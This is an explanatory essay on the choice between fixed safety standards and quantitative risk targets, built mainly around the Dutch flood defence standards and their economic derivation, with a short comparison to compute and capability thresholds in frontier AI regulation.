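# Fixed safety standards and quantitative risk targets in the regulation of catastrophic technology

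## Fixed standards and risk targets: the basic terms

Regulators have two broad ways to write safety rules for a technology that can kill many people in a single accident. A fixed standard sets a property that an inspector can check directly, such as the height of a dike, the distance between a chemical plant and the nearest houses, or an AI model's score on a test, so those who must comply don't have to calculate any risk. A risk target sets the maximum tolerable risk as a number, for example a yearly probability of death of 1 in 100,000 for anyone living near the hazard, and the owner has to show that the risk stays below it. Engineers and regulators have long experience with both in flood protection, chemical plant siting and dam safety. Governments and AI companies now face a similar choice over frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models.

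"Risk" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a staff guide from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines a hazard as something that can cause harm, and a risk as the likelihood that it will, together with a measure of the harm. A swollen river is a hazard to the town beside it. The risk is the chance that the river floods the town, together with the number of people who would drown. Regulators usually state such chances per year. A probability of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to a little under 1 percent over an eighty-year life.

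### One dike, from high water to deaths

For anyone to drown in a town on low ground behind a river dike, the water has to rise, the dike has to give way, and the flood has to reach people who have not left.

The water is the load on the dike. Hydrologists describe a water level by its exceedance probability, the chance that the water rises above it in a given year, and they estimate that chance from the peaks of past years. The records cover perhaps a hundred years, according to the Expertise Network for Flood Protection's *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2017), a Dutch handbook, so estimating the level with an exceedance probability of 1 in 10,000 requires extrapolating far beyond them.

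Whether the dike gives way also depends on its strength. Engineers write Z = R − S, where R is the strength and S the load, and the dike fails when Z drops below zero. Nobody knows R exactly, since it depends on soil that surveyors have sampled only at scattered boreholes. The failure probability is the yearly chance that Z drops below zero, from any cause and at any load. Water can pour over the crest, the inner slope can soak through and slide, or the operators of a lock can fail to close it in time. Water can also seep under the dike and carry sand away until the dike collapses, a process engineers call piping.

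The number of deaths depends on where the breach is, how fast and how deep the water rises, and how many residents have already left. Past floods suggest that about 1 in 100 people exposed die, according to the Expertise Network, and as many as 1 in 10 in small, deep polders (tracts of drained land) that fill quickly.

A rule can set a requirement at any point along this chain. It can fix the height of the crest. Dutch guidelines long required at least half a metre above the design water level, according to *Flood Risks and Safety in the Netherlands (Floris)*, a 2005 report by Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch public works agency. A rule can also limit the probability of failure or of death. The *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016), which the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) wrote for the dams it oversees, do both. They limit the yearly probability that a dam fails to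 1 in 10,000, and separately set the same limit for the yearly probability that the person most at risk dies. The two probabilities can differ a good deal for the same dam, because people may be away when it breaks, get a warning, or survive the flood.

A rule that sets the probability of the load does not set the probability of a flood. Suppose a rule requires a dike crest high enough for the water level that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded each year. Suppose the river also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of reaching some lower level, and water at that level has a 1 in 5 chance of undermining the dike by piping. The yearly probability of a flood is then at least 1 in 5,000, twice the figure in the rule, even though the crest is as high as the rule requires. Neither figure depends on how many people live behind the dike.

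A fixed standard can be based on probability, as the old Dutch flood standard was, though people sometimes assume otherwise. Before the 1953 flood, which killed 1,836 people, the Dutch raised their dikes according to the highest water level recorded locally. The Delta Committee, which the government set up after the flood, instead proposed design water levels with stated exceedance probabilities, and the resulting standards ranged from 1 in 250 to 1 in 10,000 a year. The committee had wanted to set standards for the probability of flooding itself, and calculated that 1 in 125,000 would be appropriate for South Holland. But Jongejan, Stefess and colleagues (2011) explain in *The VNK2 Project* that flood probabilities proved difficult to quantify, so the standard became a water level with an exceedance probability of 1 in 10,000. The ministry worked out that level in metres, and the dike managers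 tested each stretch of dike against it. The standard was fixed because the managers did not have to calculate the chance of a flood.

The two numbers can be far apart. When Rijkswaterstaat calculated flood probabilities from all causes together, it arrived at 1 in 2,500 a year for South Holland, four times the exceedance probability in the standard. The Expertise Network considered the margins that designers had built in and thought the same defences might have had a flood probability of around 1 in 100,000. The same water-level standard was therefore compatible with estimates that differed by a factor of forty. Rijkswaterstaat called its figures indicative, and poor knowledge of the subsoil had raised many of them. In most of the areas it studied, though, piping contributed more to the calculated probability than high water did.

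Harm followed yet another pattern. A flood in South Holland would kill between 30 and 6,100 people, depending on the breach and the evacuation. In Land van Heusden/De Maaskant, a river area where the calculated flood probability was above 1 in 100, the range was 5 to 800. In 2017 the Netherlands switched to standards based on the probability of flooding, but the Delta Programme, the national flood protection programme, reports that most of the main defences do not yet meet them.

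### Ways of counting deaths

A quantitative risk assessment joins load, failure and harm in one calculation. Analysts list the ways an accident could unfold, give each a probability and a death toll, and combine these figures. Different ways of combining them produce different measures of risk, and a dike that passes on one measure may fail on another.

Individual risk is the yearly probability that one person at a given place dies from the hazard. For floods the Expertise Network calculates it as

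individual risk = probability of flooding × mortality × (1 − fraction evacuated)

If the probability of a flood is 1 in 1,000 a year, 1 in 100 people caught in it die, and nobody evacuates, a resident's risk of dying in a flood is 1 in 100,000 a year, which is the Dutch limit. If nine in ten residents evacuate in time, the risk is the same with a dike that fails ten times as often.

Societal risk is the risk of accidents that kill many people at once. If 100 people live behind the dike in that example, again with no evacuation, a flood kills one of them on average. If 100,000 people live there, a flood kills about 1,000. The yearly probability of a flood is 1 in 1,000 in both cases, and each resident has an individual risk of 1 in 100,000, so a rule that limits only individual risk treats the two cases alike.

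An FN curve shows the difference. It plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N, usually with logarithmic scales on both axes. On the Expertise Network's curve for the whole of the Netherlands, floods with at least 1,000 deaths had a probability of 1 in 5,000 a year in 2015. To draw such a curve, analysts rank the scenarios by death toll and add up the probabilities, starting with the deadliest. For example, a dam might fail in one way that kills 1,000 people, with a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, or in another that kills 100, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year. Its curve would be at 1 in 100,000 for N = 1,000 and at 11 in 100,000 for N = 100. A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph and require the curve to stay below it.

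Annualized life loss is the expected number of deaths per year, calculated by multiplying the probability of each way of failing by the deaths it would cause and adding the results. For the dam just described, it is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. FERC, which calls the measure average annual life loss, regards 0.001 or more as unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances. A single number makes dams easier to compare, but it doesn't show how many people one accident would kill. A hazard that kills one person every fifty years also has an annualized life loss of 0.02.

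In British law, and in much dam safety practice elsewhere, risks below a limit on any of these measures must still be made "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing them until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the gain. The test goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. In HSE's illustration, spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly proportionate. Unlike ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the test can require a measure that costs more than it is worth. In practice HSE's inspectors seldom do the calculation, and in the great majority of cases they compare the employer's precautions with established good practice.

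### Closer to harm, harder to check

For frontier AI, the chain runs from training compute (the number of operations used to train a model) to the model's capabilities, then to the chance that someone misuses it or that its operators lose control of it, and finally to harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) treat compute as a proxy for capabilities and capabilities as a proxy for risk. They label the compute end "measurable" and the risk end "intrinsically relevant". A trigger is a preset value that brings a duty into force when a model crosses it. A compute threshold is a trigger set in training operations, such as the 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act. A capability threshold is a trigger based on what the model can do, usually judged by tests, and several AI companies already have them. AI papers often call a risk target a risk threshold. The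 parallel with the dike is loose, since compute does not press on a safeguard as water does, and a person who wants to misuse a model can look for weak spots in its safeguards.

In both chains, a rule further along is closer to what matters but harder to check. Rijkswaterstaat described the old water-level standards as fairly easy to test but of no help in judging the probability or the risk of flooding. A surveyor can measure the height of a crest in a morning, but a failure probability is a judgment that changes when the analysts learn something. The agency's first calculation for the Boerengatsluis, a lock near Rotterdam, gave a failure probability of 1 in 300 a year. Nothing on the site had changed when the analysts then took account of a dike behind the lock and calculated a probability of 1 in 48,000 that both would fail.

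A standard for risk itself adds another kind of difficulty, because different bodies are responsible for the probability of a flood and for its consequences. If a developer builds an industrial estate behind an unchanged dike, the risk goes up, even though the water board that maintains the dike had no say in the building. Rijkswaterstaat expected such a standard to be complex to enforce for this reason. The makers of AI models are in a similar position. Koessler and colleagues point out that the risk from a model depends partly on how many malicious people want to use it and on how well society has prepared. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but harder to evaluate reliably.

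Rules at the near end of the chain have the opposite weakness. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ widely in what they can do.

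A regulator can try to combine a fixed standard with a risk target by using a surrogate criterion, an easily checked requirement chosen so that meeting it keeps risk below the target. The Delta Committee made an early attempt when it moved from a flood probability of 1 in 125,000 to a water level with a probability of 1 in 10,000. This step relied on the assumption that very high water would be the main cause of floods, which piping later put in doubt.

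Someone who has to write a rule of this kind must take these steps, and will probably have to go back over some of them:

1. Choose the link in the chain that the rule will measure.
2. Set the number, weighing the cost of protection against the harm it prevents and deciding what minimum of safety to guarantee each person.
3. Decide whether accidents with many deaths need a stricter limit of their own.
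4. Decide what the owners of existing structures or systems must do, and how soon, if these do not meet the number.
5. Estimate the risk, and settle how much uncertainty the estimate may carry before it is useless for enforcement.
6. Turn the result into something an inspector can check, and fix the occasions on which someone must redo the calculation behind it.

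## Choosing what the rule measures: Dutch flood standards

Since 2017, Dutch law has limited the probability of a flood. For almost sixty years before that, the standard was a water level that a dike had to withstand. Dike managers could test a dike against a water level with a prescribed calculation, and they are still learning how to test one against a flood probability.

### The water level as a standard

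The storm surge of 1953 flooded about 2,000 square kilometres of land. The Delta Committee advised the government to close off several sea inlets, which would shorten the coastline by about 700 kilometres, and the Delta Act of 1958 started this work. For the remaining dikes, the committee weighed the cost of reinforcement against the reduction in flood risk. A flood would do the most harm in the west of the country, so the west got the strictest standard, 1 in 10,000 a year. The committee considered only the coast, but later committees extended its method to the river dikes. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection maps the old standards in six classes: 1 in 250, 500, 1,250, 2,000, 4,000 and 10,000.

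These standards covered the primary defences, about 3,500 kilometres of dikes, dunes, dams and locks that hold back the sea and the large rivers and lakes. Water boards, which are regional authorities with elected boards and their own taxes, manage most of them. Rijkswaterstaat manages a small share, including the big dams and storm surge barriers.

Managers followed an official manual to test whether a dike was high and strong enough for the design water level, although the number in the law covered only the water. The HWBP's *Opgave- en ontwikkelbehoeftegesprekken*, a 2024 report by the programme through which the state and the water boards pay for dike reinforcement, describes how the test worked. The prescribed calculation gave a technical verdict, and a manager with good reasons could add a different one. A manager who lacked the information to decide could enter "no verdict" and collect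 more. If a dike was too low, the manager knew by how many centimetres.

### Why the water level fell short

Piping or a sliding slope can breach a dike while the river is still below the design level. In 1995 the Rhine carried 12,000 cubic metres a second, less than the 12,850 measured in 1926, but nobody could guarantee that the dikes would hold, so the authorities evacuated 250,000 people.

After that scare the government reinforced dikes along the rivers and, in a programme called Room for the River, widened the rivers to lower high-water levels. In a 2023 letter to parliament (*Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat*), the infrastructure minister wrote that the widening had mainly made up for dikes that were too low. More recent knowledge showed that the dikes still needed a good deal of strengthening.

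The old law also set a single exceedance probability for a whole ring of dikes and high ground, although the threat and the consequences of a breach can differ from one part of a ring to another. The Gelderse Vallei, a valley in the centre of the country, lies between two ridges, with a dike along the Rhine at its southern end and dikes along a chain of lakes at its northern end. Both ends had the same standard under the old law but have different standards under the new one.

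The population and economy behind the dikes had also grown since the government set the old standards, which did not explicitly account for the risk to life. About 9 million people now live in the area that could flood, and the country earns about 70 percent of its GDP there.

Cost was also a reason for the change. The HWBP traces the old approach to the period after the 1953 flood, when the country resolved that such a flood must never happen again, and the new one to the years after the 2008 financial crisis. Policymakers then reasoned that the Netherlands faced no acute danger, that nobody could rule out a flood altogether, and that limited funds should go where they did the most good. In *Implementing risk based flood defence standards*, written for Rijkswaterstaat, Slomp (2016) stated that meeting the old standards under the old testing rules would have cost too much and taken too long.

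### VNK2, the trial run

The flood standard that the Delta Committee had wanted was slow to become feasible. According to Slomp, researchers laid the technical groundwork between 1980 and 1990. They still had to show that flood probabilities could be calculated for the whole country's dikes.

The national flood risk analysis (VNK2) was the largest trial. Its analysts used PC-Ring, a program from the Dutch research institute TNO that combined simplified models of water levels and waves with simplified models of how a dike can fail. The old test checked whether a dike would hold at a given design water level. PC-Ring also accounted for the likelihood of each load and the uncertainty in the dike's strength, so a dike with a high crest on poor soil could be given a high probability of failure.

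For policy, VNK2's main result was that the approach was feasible, and the ministry used its findings to sharpen the proposed standards. But specialists in probability had carried out VNK2, and the water boards would have to assess their dikes themselves. Slomp saw it as a major problem that the boards had no software they could use without such specialists. The assessment method for 2017 therefore had three steps: simple decision rules, then a calculation with fixed safety factors, much like the existing one, and finally a full probabilistic analysis.

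### What the law has required since 2017

The new standards took effect on 1 January 2017. The law divides the primary defences into segments, 237 at the latest count, and limits the yearly probability of flooding for each. Within each segment, the threat and the consequences of a breach are roughly uniform. Twenty-two segments protect other defences instead of land, such as the Afsluitdijk, the causeway that separates the IJsselmeer from the sea. For these, the law limits the probability that the structure fails.

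According to Slomp, the standards range from 1 in 300 to 1 in 100,000 a year. They come in classes, each about three times as strict as the one before, such as 1 in 300, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 3,000. Everyone behind a primary defence is entitled to an individual risk of no more than 1 in 100,000 a year, and the limit is stricter where a flood would kill many people or do great economic damage.

Each segment has two values. The lower limit is the largest flood probability that the law tolerates. The signalling value is an early warning, usually set at a smaller probability, though for some segments the two are equal. Once the flood probability rises above the signalling value, the manager has to start preparing maintenance or reinforcement, and should finish the work before the probability reaches the lower limit. If the probability is already above the lower limit, the manager must bring the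 segment up to standard by 2050. Until then the manager has to keep it as safe as possible with the means available, for example by inspecting it more often, practising the closure of locks or keeping sandbags and barriers ready.

The manager assesses each segment at least once every twelve years and reports to the minister. The Inspectie Leefomgeving en Transport, the environment and transport inspectorate, supervises this and explains the procedure in *Landelijk beeld van de staat van de primaire waterkeringen* (2023). Its inspectors check that the manager followed the assessment rules and, if so, issue a declaration of conformity. A water board needs this declaration to get HWBP money for a reinforcement. The state pays half of such a project, the water boards together pay 40 percent, and the board that manages the dike pays the other 10 percent.

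### The first assessment round

By the end of 2022 the managers had assessed all 237 segments and put each in one of five categories.

| Category | Flood probability of the segment | Share of segments |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | Well below the signalling value | 3% |
| A | Below the signalling value | 25% |
| B | Above the signalling value, but within the lower limit | 10% |
| C | Above the lower limit | 36% |
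| D | Far above the lower limit | 26% |

Sixty-two percent of the segments did not meet the legal standard, but a whole segment can fail because of one weak point, such as a single lock, or a combination of weak points. All six of the country's storm surge barriers met a separate requirement on how reliably they close, yet the segments containing the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam and the Ramspol barrier failed. The ministry says the work needed there is on the adjoining dikes. The government had also set the standards for the population, economy and climate it expected in 2050, so it did not expect most dikes to pass in 2022.

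The law sets the standards as flood probabilities, but the inspectorate reported that the managers could not yet determine these precisely because their software was not suitable. The managers instead estimated roughly how far each segment was from its standard, and the categories reflect those estimates. The verdicts on 49 segments were only provisional, which was allowed once a manager had shown that the segment did not belong in category D. The sector agreed to settle these cases by 2028.

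Nearly all the dunes on the North Sea coast met their standards, but most segments along the Maas in Noord-Brabant and Gelderland were in category D, as were many along the branches of the Rhine. The ministry attributed this mainly to stricter standards for towns and businesses that had grown, and to new knowledge about the strength of dikes. Further south along the Maas, many segments fell into category C, and one reason was piping, a kind of weakness that the old numbers did not reflect.

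### From failed segments to kilometres and euros

A segment that fails usually needs work on only part of its length. In 2014, before the change, the government expected to reinforce about 1,500 kilometres of dike by 2050, at a cost of €8.5 billion to €13.8 billion in 2013 prices. After the first round, consultants working for the ministry raised the length to nearly 2,000 kilometres and put the cost at about €24 billion, with a 70 percent chance that it would fall between €15.7 billion and €32.9 billion. The reform was meant partly to save money, but it led to an estimate almost twice the roughly €12.6 billion that the state and the water boards would contribute between 2023 and 2050 under existing agreements.

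The HWBP then asked engineers from the water boards and outside specialists to review the results segment by segment. In November 2024 it reported that about 1,360 kilometres would probably need work, and called the figure from the first round an absolute upper bound. The specialists expected no work on 68 segments, 29 percent of the total.

According to the HWBP, the first round had overstated the problem because many managers carried it out as they had under the old law, when they had to prove that a dike was safe and resolved any doubt by assuming the worse case. A limit on flood probability instead calls for the most realistic estimate the evidence allows, with uncertainty included in the calculation. Managers who assumed the worst about the soil, the waves and each way of failing, without looking at the segment as a whole, calculated a flood probability that was too high.

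The software encouraged this by including separate criteria for each way of failing in each stretch of dike, at least four and sometimes a thousand times as strict as the limit for the whole segment. The criteria were meant to filter out stretches that needed no further attention, but managers used them as the pass mark. In one case the calculation showed a piping problem at a dike with a broad strip of land on its river side. The managers had counted only the part of that strip in their official register. Counting its full width would greatly reduce the problem, though by how much depended on soil that nobody had yet investigated.

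The old "no verdict" result had also disappeared, so if managers could not prove a dike safe within the time and budget of the assessment, they reported that it needed work. The HWBP compares the situation to 3,500 cars about to leave for Paris. 1,750 certainly have enough petrol, 1,070 certainly do not, and the other 680 need a closer look. Filling up all 680 would be sensible if petrol were free, but the specialists expected 290 to need it.

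The figure of 1,360 kilometres also has weaknesses. It came from expert discussions, and the HWBP did not commission new calculations to check them. The specialists assumed good maintenance until 2050, left out damage by burrowing beavers, and mostly reused the first-round results for locks and similar structures. In 25 segments they expected more work than the first round had suggested, mainly because asphalt coverings were ageing. About 700 kilometres need further study. Even so, the estimate is probably closer to the truth than the figure of 2,000 kilometres, because it separates dikes known to be weak from those about which too little is known.

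### Harder to apply, harder to explain

Some of the calculated flood probabilities were higher than the dike managers expected from their own experience, and the ministry conceded that limited models and conservative assumptions were part of the reason. It had agreed with the water boards beforehand to treat the first round of assessments as a period of learning. In July 2023, the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Regeling veiligheid primaire waterkeringen 2023* (2023) replaced the assessment rules of 2017. In the second round, which runs until 2034, managers are to rely less on one set of standard rules and more on how they expect each dike to behave.

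This is a real concession for the regulator, because two competent managers may judge the same dike differently, and an inspector cannot settle the matter by repeating a prescribed calculation. The HWBP accepts this. In its view, an assessment lies between hard facts and common sense and must include a check on whether a calculated result is believable. It also warns that because the declaration of conformity opens the way to funding, managers put their effort into obtaining it rather than into finding out how their dikes behave.

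The standards have been hard to explain to residents for another reason. The law requires the government to review them every twelve years, and the first review identified 36 segments where a change was worth considering. In January 2026, the minister announced plans to relax the limits for some of them (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat*, 2026). The limit would go from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 a year on the island of Schiermonnikoog, and from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 100 for one segment on Terschelling. The original calculations assumed that too few islanders could reach a safe place in time, and newer flood simulations showed a smaller chance of deaths in some areas. Along the Hollandsche IJssel, a river near Rotterdam, one limit would become three times looser, partly because the storm surge barrier at its mouth closes more reliably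 than before.

A water-level standard could not have accounted for evacuation in this way. The change also saves money, since most of a planned dike reinforcement on Schiermonnikoog is no longer needed. Administrators in the north still asked for a separate standard for the islands. The minister refused, arguing that the method had to be the same everywhere and that spending on needlessly strict standards would leave less money for dikes that urgently needed work. The minister also said that the islands had enough places to shelter and that the state would help work out a broader safety strategy for them.

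The water boards concerned supported the method but worried about how to explain it, and they would have liked their governing boards to be involved sooner. The ministry promised to help them tailor the explanation to each region. This may make little difference, because islanders can see how high a dike is but have to trust that a limit ten times looser still keeps the yearly risk of drowning below 1 in 100,000.

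### Progress towards 2050

By January 2026, 230 of the 1,400 kilometres that need reinforcement met the standard, according to the minister's letter. The HWBP had been running for about ten years, so it had finished some 23 kilometres a year. It needs to average almost 49 a year to complete the rest by 1 January 2050. The finished kilometres understate the work done so far, since another few hundred were in preparation or under construction. However, costs are rising faster than inflation, and projects do not always reach their milestones on time.

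The government has kept its 2050 deadline for giving everyone behind the dikes basic protection, but *Deltaprogramma 2027* (Nationaal Deltaprogramma, 2026) concludes that the country must step up its efforts. *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that Co Verdaas, the commissioner who leads the national Delta Programme, wants spending on flood defences, fresh water and climate adaptation to rise from about 1 percent of GDP to at least 2 percent. The state and the water boards have agreed on extra money for the dikes from 2030 to 2036. In *Antwoord op de vragen over het jaarverslag van het Deltafonds*, its answers to parliament on the 2025 accounts of the fund that pays for this work, the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat said it would monitor the effect so that the government can decide in 2030 whether more is needed to meet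 the deadline.

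## Setting the number from costs, benefits and individual risk

The Dutch use two calculations to set the tolerable flood probability for a stretch of dike. One weighs the cost of a stronger dike against the damage it would prevent. The other finds the flood probability that keeps each resident's yearly risk of dying in a flood within the limit of 1 in 100,000. The smaller of the two probabilities normally determines the legal standard.

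### Van Dantzig's optimum

The cost calculation goes back to David van Dantzig, a mathematician who advised the Delta Committee after the 1953 flood. Statisticians had found no practical upper limit to the height of a storm surge, so any dike would leave some chance of a flood. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956), van Dantzig therefore looked for the dike height that minimizes the sum of building costs and expected flood damage.

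His simplest version covers a single polder. If the sea stays below the level at which the dike breaks, the polder loses nothing, and if it rises above that level, the polder loses everything. Workers repair the dike within a year, and the odds are then the same as before. Measurements at Hook of Holland, on the coast near Rotterdam, suggested that the chance of exceeding a given level halves with every 21 to 25 centimetres of height. TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, from an online engineering textbook, derives the optimum in a few steps:

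1. Raising the dike from height h₀ to height h costs I₀ + c(h − h₀), where I₀ is a fixed cost and c the cost per metre.
2. The yearly flood probability is P = e^(−(h − A)/B). A is a constant for the location, and B is the extra height that divides the probability by e, or about 2.7.
3. A flood does damage S, so the expected damage is P × S a year. Over all future years, at a discount rate r, that is worth P × S / r today.
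4. The total cost is I₀ + c(h − h₀) + P × S / r.
5. The total is lowest where a little more height costs exactly as much as it saves, which means c = P × S / (r × B). Rearranging gives **P = c × r × B / S**.

Suppose an extra metre of dike costs €100 million, the discount rate is 4 percent, B is 0.33 metres and a flood would do €20 billion of damage. The best flood probability is then 100 million × 0.04 × 0.33 / 20 billion, or about 1 in 15,000 a year. At that probability, the expected damage is €1.32 million a year, or €33 million in present value. Another centimetre of dike would cost €1 million and cut the probability by 3 percent, which would avoid about €1 million of that damage. At a flood probability of 1 in 1,000, the same centimetre would avoid about €15 million.

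The fixed cost does not appear in the result, but it can make the project not worth doing, so an analyst still has to check that the total cost is lower than the cost of leaving the dike as it is.

For South Holland, the Delta Committee used damage of 24.2 billion guilders, a cost of 40.1 million guilders per metre, the same B of 0.33 metres and a rate of 1.5 percent. The rate was low because van Dantzig subtracted expected economic growth from the interest rate. These inputs give the committee's probability of 1 in 125,000 and a dike height of 5.83 metres. The 1 in 10,000 water level that became law was 5 metres at Hook of Holland. According to Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, one reason for the lower level was that the committee guessed floods would be 12.5 times rarer than water above the design level. Van Dantzig, who had recommended about 6 metres,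 was greatly disappointed.

### Growth and repeated investment

Eijgenraam, an economist at the CPB Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis, called van Dantzig's solution "both incomplete and wrong". It left out when to raise a dike again, and its error was to restore the same flood probability after every reinforcement. If that probability stays constant, the expected loss grows as the area behind the dike gets richer. Eijgenraam showed that the expected loss should instead stay within a fixed band, so the flood probability has to fall over time.

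Van Dantzig's way of handling growth also fails when the growth rate is close to the discount rate. The Dutch economy grew by roughly 3.8 percent a year in the half century after the flood. Subtracting that from a discount rate of 4 percent leaves 0.2 percent, which makes the dike height given by the formula absurdly large.

Every dike reinforcement has fixed costs, so it is cheaper to build a lot at once and then wait. With van Dantzig's data for the western Netherlands, the best plan in Eijgenraam's model is to raise the dike by 236 centimetres at first and by 129 centimetres every 73 years after that. The flood probability drops with each reinforcement, then slowly increases as the land sinks and the water rises.

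The law needs a single number, however. *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* (Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues, 2014) proposed a middle value between the peaks and troughs of the flood probability. Once a dike's flood probability rises above this value, its managers have roughly twenty years to plan and build before the probability becomes uneconomically high. The signalling value in the present law is based on this middle value.

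The formula for the middle value has the same form as van Dantzig's, apart from a small correction for deeper floods behind higher dikes. It is the discount rate times cost per metre times B, divided by damage. But c is now an average that includes fixed costs, r is the full discount rate, and growth enters through S, which the analysts estimated for 2050. Faster sea-level rise hardly affects the result. The country has to reinforce its dikes more often, but it still aims for about the same probability each time.

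*Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* (Kind, 2014) reported the results for the whole country, based on more than 600 simulated floods. It found that, as a rule of thumb, the efficient average interval between floods, in years, is about 38 times the damage from a flood divided by the cost of making floods ten times rarer. Van Dantzig's formula gives a similar multiplier. Making floods ten times rarer takes 2.3 × B of extra height, so at the prescribed discount rate of 5.5 percent the multiplier is 2.3 / 0.055, or 42.

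| Area | Damage in 2050 | Cost of a tenfold reduction | Damage divided by cost | Best flood probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Holland, near Rotterdam | €75.1 billion | €348 million | 216 | 1 in 13,700 |
| Betuwe | €70.8 billion | €850 million | 83 | 1 in 2,700 |
| Zutphen | €6.6 billion | €35 million | 189 | 1 in 8,700 |

A flood in Zutphen, a town on the river IJssel, would do less than a tenth as much damage as one in the Betuwe, a large area between branches of the Rhine. But Zutphen is so cheap to protect that its standard should be three times as strict as the Betuwe's.

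These results changed policy. In 2008 a second Delta Committee had advised making every standard at least ten times stricter, at an estimated cost of €11.5 billion. Eijgenraam and colleagues found that stricter standards were worthwhile in only three regions, at a cost of €3.7 billion. The other investments would have returned about 1 percent in their first year, against the required 5.5 percent. The government accepted this conclusion in 2012, and the committee's chairman did too later that year.

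### A price for lives

Van Dantzig was reluctant to put a price on lives. He considered deriving one from what the state spent on railway crossings or factory safety, but these sums varied enormously. In one calculation he doubled the figure for material damage to cover lives and other losses that have no market price. He insisted that the responsible authorities, not scientists, should choose such a factor.

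The later studies used a survey of people who live behind dikes. Suppose a million people would each pay €9 a year to cut their yearly risk of dying in a flood from 10 in a million to 1 in a million. Together they would pay €9 million to prevent nine deaths, which makes the "value of a statistical life" €1 million. The survey's figure was about €7 million, and Kind added €100,000 for a serious injury and €2,500 for the stress and inconvenience of an evacuation. Such losses made up about 30 percent of total damage on average. For road safety, the value of a statistical life was only €2.5 million. Eijgenraam and colleagues attribute the gap to people's lack of control over floods and a strong feeling that protection is the government's job.

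### The floor for every resident

Even with a price on lives, the economic optimum can leave a few people in a remote polder at high risk, because protecting them costs more than the total damage justifies. The legal limit on individual risk therefore serves as a floor under everyone's safety. Rearranging the formula for individual risk gives the highest flood probability that the floor allows:

P = (1/100,000) / (mortality × share not evacuated)

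If 1 percent of the people caught in a flood die and half the residents leave in time, the limit is 0.00001 / (0.01 × 0.5) = 0.002, or 1 in 500 a year. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection gives the results for three kinds of polder:

| Type of polder | Mortality | Limit if nobody leaves | Limit if 90 percent leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and deep | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Large and deep | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
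| Shallow | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |

The analysts averaged mortality over each neighbourhood, defined by its postcode, and based each dike segment's limit on the most dangerous neighbourhood. The evacuation figure averages several scenarios, always including a flood without warning. If a neighbourhood can flood through more than one dike segment, the probabilities add up, so each segment needs a stricter limit.

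The level of the floor was a political choice. The second Delta Committee had proposed 1 in a million, about the Dutch limit for people living near chemical plants. Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues (2010), in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands*, doubted that this was feasible for floods. The committee's figure would have turned the 1 in 500 of the example into 1 in 5,000. A textbook chapter, *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands*, justifies the looser figure on the grounds that flooding is a more "natural" hazard than an industrial accident and that far more people are exposed to it. The second reason is mostly about cost, since sharing a risk with millions of others does not make it smaller for each resident.

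A better evacuation plan can be enough to meet the floor, and STOWA, the water boards' research foundation, notes that this is sometimes an alternative to reinforcing the dike. The minister defended the looser limits planned for the Wadden islands by telling the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, that the floor of 1 in 100,000 would stay the same and only the dike standards derived from it would change. A dike with a limit of 1 in 100 meets the floor only if a flood would kill no more than 1 in 1,000 residents, including those who had already evacuated in the count of residents.

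### From two results to a legal class

In the worked examples, the economic optimum is 1 in 15,000 and the floor is 1 in 500, so the regulator uses the optimum, which is stricter. If the regulator rounds to the nearest legal class on a logarithmic scale, as Kind did for his map, the dividing line between the 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 30,000 classes is about 1 in 17,000, so the dike goes into the 1 in 10,000 class.

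In a small, deep polder with the same building costs and discount rate, a flood might do only €500 million of damage. The economically optimal flood probability would then be about 1 in 380. But if 10 percent of the residents would die and nobody could leave in time, the floor requires 1 in 10,000, which puts the polder in the same class as the much richer one.

The floor sets the standard for about a third of the segments, according to the Expertise Network. For six others, the government also considered how many people a single flood could kill. It could adjust the standards further for things the calculations left out, such as Schiphol airport and the gas fields in the north.

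### How much the inputs matter

The optimum is almost proportional to the discount rate. In the first example, a rate of 2 percent gives 1 in 30,000, and the prescribed 5.5 percent gives 1 in 11,000. Eijgenraam points out that every other input has a clear technical meaning, whereas the discount rate is to some extent a matter of choice. Van Dantzig found it hard to see why the safety of later generations should depend on the interest rate at an arbitrary moment, and used that rate only because he found nothing better in the economic data.

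The value assigned to a life strongly affects the optimal standard in some places but barely affects it in others. For the part of South Holland near Rotterdam, Kind estimated 3,131 deaths and total damage of €36 billion at the values of the time, including about €22 billion for the deaths. With the road-safety value of €2.5 million per life, the total would fall to about €22 billion and the optimal standard would loosen from 1 in 13,700 to roughly 1 in 8,300. In the Betuwe, where he expected 344 deaths and €34 billion of damage, the same change would lower the total by less than 5 percent.

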